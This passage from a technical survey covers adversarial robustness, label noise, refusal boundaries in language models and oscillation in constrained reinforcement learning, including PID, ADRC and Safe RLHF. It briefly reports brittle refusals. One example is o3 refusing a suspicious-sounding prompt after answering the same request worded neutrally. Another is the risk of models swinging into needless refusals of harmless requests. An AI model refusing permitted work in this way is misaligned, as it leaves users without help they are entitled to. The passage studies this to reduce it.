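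The likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images, which have few close neighbours. Suppose half of all inputs fall into 10 common groups and the other half into 10,000 rare ones, and an attacker can move an input anywhere within its group. With 1,000 examples, 10% of them mislabelled at random, almost every common group contains a wrong label, so about half of all inputs are vulnerable. If the same 100 errors fall only in the rare groups, they affect at most 100 of the 10,000, and about 0.5% of inputs are vulnerable.

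### Non-robust features and bugs

Many researchers think memorised labels are not the main cause of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that a tiny change to the input can remove or reverse. For example, a faint texture that people never notice might distinguish cats from dogs in almost every photograph. A network that used this texture would be accurate but fragile, even if every label were right. In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) see no obvious link between memorisation and adversarial attacks.

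The main experiment alters images so that a network assigns them to a randomly chosen class, then labels them with that class. The labels look wrong to a person. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They trained a new network only on such images, and it correctly classified 62.0% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% by guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

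Some adversarial examples contain almost no features that help a classifier generalise. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that exploit faults in one classifier. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, training on such images gave only 11.3% accuracy. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues accept that bugs can exist and note a dataset of Nakkiran's on which standard networks become vulnerable only with label noise or overfitting.

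To measure how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues showed each successful adversarial example to four other networks trained in the same way. They called the example a bug if it hardly changed the other networks' outputs. In the table, this means a change of less than a tenth of the usual difference between images of the two classes. The table also covers sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly.

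| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack, standard | Bugs among successful attacks, standard | Accuracy under attack, SAM | Bugs among successful attacks, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Bugs dominate only the weakest attacks, which limits how much memorisation can explain. But the measure does not cleanly separate memorised labels from non-robust features. All five networks learned from the same labels, so they could all misclassify the same regions around mislabelled images, and attacks that exploit those regions would not count as bugs.

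### When a closer fit and more data make predictions less robust

In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) study how closely a method can fit noisy targets before it must lose robustness. They consider networks and other methods that predict a number, as a reward model does. In one simulation, they fitted a curve to 80 noisy points with inputs between −2 and 2. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions.

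| Method | Unperturbed inputs | Inputs moved by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth local fit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same fit, forced to within 0.9 of every target | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same fit, forced to within 0.3 of every target | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local fit through every target | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Neural network through every target | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The local fit through every target is only slightly worse than the smooth fit on unperturbed inputs, but its error is five times as large on perturbed inputs. The neural network's results varied widely between repetitions.

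Peng and Yang prove that this loss is unavoidable for any method that fits every target to within a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation. Perturbations then add an error that at first grows in proportion to $nr^d$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $r$ the attacker's budget and $d$ the dimension. The quantity $nr^d$ is roughly the number of training examples an attacker can reach from a given input. In the simulation, an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can reach two of 80 examples on average, but between seven and eight of 300. The attacker can choose the example with the largest error, so more data makes a closely fitted curve less robust. Letting the fitting tolerance grow slowly with the data, in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$, avoids the extra error.

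Higher dimensions weaken the effect because the examples lie further apart. The theory of benign overfitting also relies on high dimensions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all such work on neural networks assumes far more dimensions than data points.

### Reward models and language-model policies

None of these experiments trained a reward model or a language model. Reward models are often trained on each human comparison only once or a few times, so they seldom fit every label, and the theorems about perfect fits do not apply to them directly. An attacker also cannot change a sentence by an arbitrarily small amount, and the closest equivalent is a rewording that keeps the meaning.

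Wrong labels can make a reward model fragile even if it does not memorise them. Reward models usually learn a difference in score $g$ such that $1/(1+e^{-g})$ matches the probability that raters prefer the first answer. If the first answer is clearly better but 1% of the labels are wrong, the best $g$ is $\ln(0.99/0.01)$, or about 4.6. With 20% wrong labels, it is only 1.4. A rewording that lowers $g$ by 2 would reverse the ranking at 20% wrong labels but not at 1%, assuming that the noise does not also shrink the effect of the rewording.

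For policies, the closest parallel is the fixed wrong answer keys discussed earlier, because they repeat the same error on every pass. A policy can also memorise wrong examples if the trainer repeats a small dataset many times during supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy imitates written answers.

A direct test would flip different shares of the preference labels, train one reward model briefly and another until it fits all the labels, and count how often rewording reverses a ranking. A similar test for refusals would mislabel some requests and count how often a paraphrase switches the model from refusing to complying. Both tests should include human errors as well as random ones. Human errors on unusual images did little harm, but annotators probably disagree most about borderline requests, which are where the refusal boundary lies.

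### Refusal boundaries and all-or-nothing targets

A boundary can be brittle even when every label follows the rules correctly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at OpenAI. Refusal training treats each request as either safe, to be answered fully, or unsafe, to be refused. In the paper's example, two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

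Safe-completion training grades the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, while a minor one loses only part of the reward. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

Suppose a general outline has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and a full answer has $h = 1$. The full answer earns the most if its safety score $s$ is above 0.6, and the outline earns the most if that score is below 0.6. The best policy still switches abruptly at 0.6, but the alternative to a full answer is now an outline instead of a bare refusal.

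Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which each model's answer was more helpful, without counting ties.

| Comparison | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe-completion | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completion |
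|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

On a larger, automatically graded set of about 9,000 prompts, the matched safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful applications. It was about as safe on clearly malicious requests overall, though slightly less safe on those about illicit behaviour. Its helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, partly because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2.

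These results support graded rewards, but they do not measure how often a rewording changes the model's behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence that graded rewards make the boundary less brittle. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the refusal boundary and steers the model towards adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

### What the remedies cost

Networks usually learn wrong labels late, so early stopping can end training before they fit those labels. In Sanyal and colleagues' two-digit task, the network had learned the correct examples by iteration 20 and had few adversarial examples. By iteration 160 it had also fitted the wrong labels and had many more adversarial examples. It is hard to know when to stop. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tested a stopping signal on simple networks with artificial errors.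 The signal worked at low noise rates but failed at high ones, where even stopping by accuracy on noisy validation labels did better.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes other methods, which try to correct the labels, leave out suspicious examples or use a loss that is less sensitive to errors. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. Its gradient with respect to that label's score has size $1-p$. A less sensitive loss is $1-p$, whose gradient has size $p(1-p)$. If the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.001, this gradient is a thousand times smaller than the usual one, so the wrong label affects training less. But the gradient is also smaller for the correct label of an unusual image that the network has not yet learned.

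*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a more selective method, a regulariser tested on the ImageNet photograph dataset with 10% of the labels wrong. It reduced the network's fit to the wrong labels while accuracy on correctly labelled training images stayed high. The experiment measured accuracy, so it does not show whether the network also became more robust.

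Adversarial training attacks each training example and teaches the network to classify the altered version correctly. An attack with ten steps makes each update require about eleven times as much computation. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised accuracy under attacks of 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.1% to 87.8%. SAM was no better than standard training against attacks that use non-robust features, so it cannot replace adversarial training.

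Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks leave some wrong labels unfitted. When they randomised 15% of the MNIST training labels, the trained network disagreed with 997 labels, 994 of which had been randomised. But the randomisation made several thousand labels wrong, so the network must still have fitted most of them. Adversarially trained networks also failed to fit rare but correctly labelled images, which partly explains their lower accuracy on new images.

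Graded targets give a borderline case an intermediate value instead of forcing it to one extreme. If three of five raters consider a request harmful, the trainer can set the target to 0.6 instead of 1. This requires several judgements per example. Safe-completion training also needs graders that reliably distinguish minor violations from severe ones.

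## Enforcing constraints without oscillation

Safe-completion training multiplies helpfulness by safety, so its formula fixes how much of one can make up for a lack of the other. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two scores separate. Besides the reward, the trainer records a cost, such as 1 for every step a robot spends touching a hazard, and sets a limit $d$ on the average cost per episode. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the problem is

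$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Most trainers solve it with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, an adjustable price on cost. The policy maximises $J - \lambda(J_C - d)$, and after each batch the trainer changes the price in proportion to the measured violation:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + K_I\,(J_C - d)\right)$$

If the limit is 25, the cost is 60 and $K_I$ is 0.01, the Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.35. It keeps rising, by less each time as the cost falls, until the cost is back to 25. The multiplier is then at its peak, so it pushes the cost well below the limit and the policy gives up reward it could have kept. The multiplier then falls until the cost exceeds the limit again.

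### A cycle in two variables

The smallest model of this has a violation $x$ and a price $m$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 - m, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = x$$

Pursuing reward raises the violation $x$ at a rate of 1, and the multiplier $m$ lowers it at a rate of $m$. The system is in equilibrium when $x = 0$ and $m = 1$. Starting from $x = m = 0$, the solution is $x = \sin t$ and $m = 1 - \cos t$. The violation peaks when the multiplier reaches its equilibrium value of 1. Because the violation is still positive then, the multiplier keeps rising and reaches 2 by the time the violation ends.

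The squared distance from the balance point, $x^2 + (m-1)^2$, never changes, because its derivative is $2x(1-m) + 2(m-1)x = 0$. The system therefore circles that point forever. Over a full circle, the violation $x$ averages 0 and the multiplier $m$ averages 1, so the average is exactly right, although the policy at any given moment almost never is.

Real training moves in discrete steps, which makes the cycle worse. If both variables are updated simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the balance point by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so the distance doubles in about 140 steps, or a little over two turns. In practice, the growth is limited because the Lagrange multiplier cannot fall below zero. It stays at zero until the constraint is violated again, and the next turn starts from there. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that such steps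 diverge at any positive learning rate on the objective $xy$, which is the same system with the multiplier measured from its balance value.

### Damping the cycle

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the usual update as integral control, in which a controller responds only to accumulated error. In their robot experiments the price lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, as it does in the example. They added two terms from standard control engineering:

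$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current violation, $I$ the accumulated violation and $\partial$ the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term reacts at once, and the derivative term reacts before the cost reaches the limit. The combination is called PID control.

In the two-variable example, adding a proportional term changes the multiplier from $m$ to $m + Kx$. The violation then follows $\ddot x + K\dot x + x = 0$, the equation of a damped spring. The values in the table again start from zero violation and a zero multiplier.

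| $K$ | Highest violation | Lowest value of $x$ | Time until $x$ stays within 0.01 of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.32 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.09 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0 | 15 |

At $K = 2$ the violation falls to zero as fast as possible without overshooting. A larger $K$ lowers the peak violation but slows the return to the limit, because the proportional part of the penalty shrinks with the violation and the accumulated part is slow to replace it.

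Stooke and colleagues tested the idea with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. On a button task with Doggo, the cost oscillated under the ordinary multiplier ($K_I = 0.01$) at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 1$ damped the oscillations at all four limits and kept the rewards high.

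They also varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude on a goal task with a cost limit of 50. Without a proportional term, raising $K_I$ made the swings in cost smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but the policy earned less reward. The example suggests why. If the Lagrange multiplier changes at a rate of $kx$ instead of $x$, the highest violation is $1/\sqrt{k}$ and the period is $2\pi/\sqrt{k}$, so both halve when $k$ quadruples, but the multiplier still swings between 0 and 2. In the experiments, a high $K_I$ likewise made the multiplier swing between extremes, which left the policy little chance to learn from rewards.

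With the proportional term, the swings were mostly indistinguishable from noise for every $K_I$ above 0.0001, and rewards stayed fairly high for $K_I$ below 0.1. The range between these values is wide for a setting that trainers otherwise have to guess.

To keep the multiplier $\lambda$ from disrupting training, Stooke and colleagues divided the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$, so a high $\lambda$ shifts weight from reward to cost without enlarging the update. They also tried scaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Multiplying all rewards by 10 normally requires a $\lambda$ 10 times as high, which makes the previous controller settings too weak. With the gradient scaling, training looked nearly the same when they multiplied or divided the rewards by 10.

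### What noisy cost estimates add

The trainer sees only an estimate of the cost from a batch of episodes. In the undamped example, random errors in the measured violation kick the system away from the balance point, and nothing brings it back. The average squared size of the circle then grows steadily with time. With damping, the variance of the violation settles at

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = s\,\frac{K^2 + 1}{2K}$$

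where $s$ is the strength of the measurement noise. The variance is lowest at $K = 1$. It is 25% higher at $K = 2$ and 2.6 times as high at $K = 5$, because a strong proportional term passes the errors straight into the price.

A derivative term is even more sensitive to noise. Suppose the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 30 and each batch contains 100 episodes. Each batch average then has a standard error of 3, and the difference between two batch averages has a standard error of 4.2. If the true cost rises by 0.5 per update, the noise in the derivative is more than eight times the signal.

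Stooke and colleagues therefore compared costs 15 updates apart. In this example, the true rise becomes 7.5, while the noise is still 4.2. They also smoothed the derivative and proportional terms with moving averages. The average for the proportional term kept 95% of its old value at each update. This cuts independent noise to about a sixth but delays the signal by about 19 updates, and delay caused the cycle. Even with this smoothing, the derivative term removed the initial overshoot on the Doggo button task.

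Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* that their multiplier still oscillated under PID control. They trained on stored data from earlier policies, which makes cost estimates less accurate. They replaced the accumulated violation with a weighted average of recent violations, so a very unsafe start no longer leaves a huge total behind.

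Averaging recent violations gives up the main advantage of an integral, which is that an accumulated total can hold the multiplier at 1 when the violation is 0. The average falls to 0 with the violation, and the multiplier falls too. In the two-variable example, the violation would settle at $1/(K_P + K_I)$ instead of 0. The paper's pseudocode differs from its formula by letting the average rise but never fall, which causes the opposite problem of keeping the multiplier high after it is no longer needed.

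### A moving target and an estimated disturbance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a different controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It changes two things. Instead of demanding the final limit from the start, the controller follows a target that begins at the current cost and tightens smoothly:

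$$r(t) = d + (x_0 - d)\,e^{-ct} + \left(v_0 + c\,(x_0 - d)\right)t\,e^{-ct}$$

Here $x_0$ is the initial cost, $v_0$ its initial rate of change and $c$ the speed of tightening. If the cost starts steady at 85, the limit is 25 and $c$ is 0.1, the target is 69 at time 10, 49 at time 20 and 27 at time 50. The controller also runs an observer, a small filter that estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the Lagrange multiplier, and corrects for it.

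The table gives the share of training during which the policy broke the limit in two driving tasks. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO that caps the KL divergence of each update.

| Training method | CarPush: plain | PID | ADRC | RacecarGoal: plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 66% | 52% | 47% | 71% | 72% | 68% |
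| TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every row, though on RacecarGoal with DDPG and TD3 its lead was within the variation between runs. Even the best combination broke the limit 29% of the time. Finished policies broke it less often. On a swimming task, the rate fell from 28% with PID to 14% with ADRC for PPO, and from 38% to 12% for TRPO.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues expand the formula for the Lagrange multiplier into a PID controller that follows the moving target, with gains that depend on the observer. The moving target seems to matter most. For PPO on RacecarGoal, removing it raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, while removing the adjustable observer gain raised it to 54%. These figures are rough, since the full method's violation rate was 33% in this test but 47% in the main comparison.

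ADRC was still sensitive to one of its remaining gains, although the paper presents it as a way to avoid hand-tuning. The violation rate was 20% with this gain at 0.01, 33% at 0.1 and 70% at 1. The automatic choice of the observer gain may also be fragile. It relies on third differences of the measured cost, whose noise has about 4.5 times the standard deviation of a single measurement, and it keeps the largest value seen. A noisy batch can therefore raise the observer gain, which strengthens the derivative term. The paper proves that ADRC tracks disturbances better than integral control when the cost really changes, but the proof doesn't cover errors in measuring the cost.

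### Making the final policy converge

Training can reach the balance point by damping the Lagrange multiplier or by changing how both the policy and the multiplier are updated. Moskovitz and colleagues show that a stable average isn't enough, using a simulated walker with a limit on its height. Averaged over several runs, training looked stable, but in a single run the walker kept switching between walking upright, which breaks the limit, and lying on the ground, which earns no reward.

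Averaging the parameters did not help either. In a small test with a neural-network policy, the averaged network did not converge, although averaging had steadied the imitation policies of Block and colleagues.

ReLOAD instead uses optimistic gradients. At each step, it replaces the current gradient $g_k$ with

$$2g_k - g_{k-1} = g_k + (g_k - g_{k-1})$$

which adds the latest change as a guess about the next one. In the two-variable example with steps of 0.1, the distance from the balance point now halves in about 137 steps instead of doubling in 140.

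Moskovitz and colleagues prove that for some objectives, both the policy and the Lagrange multiplier need the optimistic update. In the example, when only the multiplier has it, the extra term summed over many steps amounts to a proportional term with $K$ equal to the step size, 0.1. That is just enough to cancel the growth caused by discrete steps, so the system keeps circling. PID control also changes only the multiplier, but it can succeed because Stooke and colleagues were free to choose a much larger $K$.

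For neural networks, ReLOAD keeps a copy of the previous value network to compute both gradients on the same data. The walker learned to move forward on its knees, which satisfies the limit and still earns reward. Across five control tasks chosen because they make ordinary methods oscillate, ReLOAD had a higher final average score than PID control and the other baselines. The score is the reward minus a penalty for any violation, so it does not measure how often the final policies broke the limit. The convergence proof covers a convex version of the problem, not neural networks.

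In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove convergence for two methods that update the policy directly. The first uses optimistic steps and approaches an optimal policy at an exponential rate, provided that every state can occur at the start and that all optimal policies visit any given state with the same frequency. The second needs weaker assumptions. It adds an entropy bonus for the policy and shrinks the constraint's penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) slightly at every step. Its guaranteed convergence is much slower, with a bound on the number of steps that grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$ with the allowed error $\varepsilon$, apart from logarithms. Halving the error therefore multiplies the bound by at least 64.

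The decay damps the cycle but leaves some violation of the constraint. If the multiplier $m$ in the example follows $dm/dt = x - \tau m$, it can stay at 1 only if the violation $x$ stays at $\tau$. Ding and colleagues offset such violations by training against a slightly stricter limit. In their small simulation, both methods met the limit at the end, while an ordinary method was still oscillating and violated it. PID control did not oscillate but earned far less reward than the optimistic method. They used the same step size for all methods, so better PID settings might have narrowed the gap.

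Computing the best Lagrange multiplier exactly would not stop the oscillation. For a fixed policy, the objective is linear in the multiplier, so the best value is zero if the cost is below the limit and the highest allowed value if it is above. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding an entropy bonus for the policy does not remove this switching. Their method avoids it by using an objective whose best multiplier can lie between the extremes, and finds that multiplier with a short search. It met the limit on average cost in all six of their test settings.

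Some tasks need a separate Lagrange multiplier for each situation, for example when a robot must be safe everywhere and not just on average. A network predicts these multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that using a network makes oscillation worse, partly because the network also raises the multiplier in safe places near a hazard. The paper adds a quadratic penalty on violations, which takes effect immediately. In the two-variable example, a penalty of $Kx^2/2$ pushes the violation down by $Kx$, exactly like a proportional term.

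### Rare, expensive failures

All these controllers rely on an estimate of the average cost, which is unreliable in small batches when most of the cost comes from rare accidents. Suppose one episode in 1,000 ends in an accident that costs 1,000, and the limit is 0.5. The true average is 1, twice the limit. But about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no accident, so the measured cost is 0 and the penalty weight falls. One accident in a batch raises the measured cost to 10, and the weight rises by 19 times as much as it falls in a batch without accidents. The average change is right, but the policy trains with a penalty weight that drifts down for a while and then jumps.

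A limit on the average also allows accidents if they are rare enough. A policy that costs 10 in every episode and one that costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes have the same average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes them by averaging only the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. For a random cost $C$ it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ C-\nu)\right]\right\}$$

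The best $\nu$ is the threshold that separates the worst episodes from the rest. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the steady policy has a CVaR of 10. For the other policy, the worst 5% of episodes contain all the accidents and four times as many zero-cost episodes, so its CVaR is 200.

Making this distinction takes more data. In a batch of 100 episodes, the CVaR estimate depends only on the worst five, and there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains an accident, in which case the estimate is 0. With 1,000 episodes the typical error is about 63, and reducing it to 20 takes about 10,000 episodes. If costs follow a power law with index 1.5, the CVaR is finite but the variance is not, so halving the typical error takes about eight times as many episodes.

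A network that predicts the distribution of costs can reduce the need for data because it learns from all earlier episodes, but its predictions are least reliable for events that were rare in its training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared their method with WCSAC, which constrains CVaR, in two Safety Gym tasks. WCSAC kept violations about as low as their method did, but it earned much less reward.

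### Alternatives to an adjustable price

A fixed penalty cannot oscillate, but the trainer has to know the right size in advance, and even that may not be enough. In a test task from Moskovitz and colleagues, one action has a reward of 1, another has a reward of 0, and the policy may choose the first at most half of the time. With a fixed penalty for each use of the first action, the best policy always chooses that action if the penalty is below 1 and never chooses it if the penalty is above 1. At exactly 1, every mixture of the two actions is equally good, so nothing in the objective favours the half-and-half policy.

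A constraint that limits the policy therefore tends to create the kind of tie Xu describes, and an entropy bonus smooths that tie in the same way. Fixed penalties work well when the limit is strict enough for cost to dominate or loose enough for reward to dominate.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not carry a multiplier from one update to the next, so it has no accumulated multiplier that can overshoot. At each update it looks for the largest estimated gain in reward among nearby policies whose estimated cost is within the limit. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO lowers the cost instead. For example, if the cost is 40, the limit is 25 and the largest allowed step lowers the estimated cost by 10, CPO moves to 30 and continues at the next update.

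CPO's guarantee of nearly meeting the limit at every update depends on accurate cost estimates, and the method needs extra computation to check each step. Stooke and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in Safety Gym in which simple multiplier methods did at least as well as CPO. In tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, CPO failed to meet a limit of 25 on either task, while PPO and TRPO with ordinary multipliers met it but earned less reward than the new method. Barrier methods, which add a penalty that grows to infinity as the cost approaches $d$, usually have to start from a policy that already meets the limit, and noisy estimates can make even a safe policy appear to exceed it.

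A filter controls individual actions rather than the average cost. It can change a proposed action just enough to keep the predicted cost within a limit, or pick the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues do. This can prevent accidents from the start of training, before a penalty weight has had time to rise. But safety then depends on accurate predictions, and picking the lowest one favours actions whose cost is underestimated. If ten candidates are equally risky and the prediction errors are independent and normal, the lowest prediction is on average 1.5 standard deviations too low. The policy may also keep proposing dangerous actions that the filter corrects, so removing the filter later can be unsafe.

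### Separate signals for language models

Dai, Pan and colleagues applied the adjustable multiplier to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Annotators compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons to train a cost model. Training maximised the average reward while adjusting the multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit. The limit set the trade-off between helpfulness and harm, so annotators no longer had to weigh one against the other.

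In this setting, a cycle in the penalty weight on cost would make the model alternate between harmful answers and needless refusals. Suppose a full answer to a borderline but acceptable question has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.4, and a refusal has a reward of 0.1 and no cost. The best policy refuses once the weight exceeds 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. If the right weight is 2 but the weight swings between 0 and 4 during training, the model switches between answering and refusing such questions, and whether the released model answers them depends on when training stops.

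A limit on the average can also hide rare, severe harm. If 95% of answers have a harm score of −2 and 5% have a score of +30, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of 0 although one answer in 20 is very harmful. A limit on the share of harmful answers avoids this, but that share is hard to measure. If 1% of answers are harmful, a batch of 500 contains five on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the penalty weight would often change because of chance.

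A multiplier also enforces the limit only on the recorded cost. If the cost model wrongly scores ordinary medical questions as dangerous, better control of the multiplier makes the policy refuse them more consistently. A KL penalty doesn't reliably protect against rare extreme errors in the cost model either, because the multiplier scales those errors before they enter the reward.

The safe-completion reward of Yuan and colleagues multiplies helpfulness $h$ by safety $s$, and it needs no adjustable penalty weight. A small gain in safety raises the reward $h/s$ times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. This ratio depends only on the answer, so there is no accumulated weight that can overshoot. However, the formula does not limit the share of unsafe answers, so a developer who needs a limit has to measure that share afterwards.

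The PID, ADRC and ReLOAD experiments all used simulated control tasks, so they do not show how much these methods would help a language model. A fair test would count both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests at every checkpoint, because a model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers.
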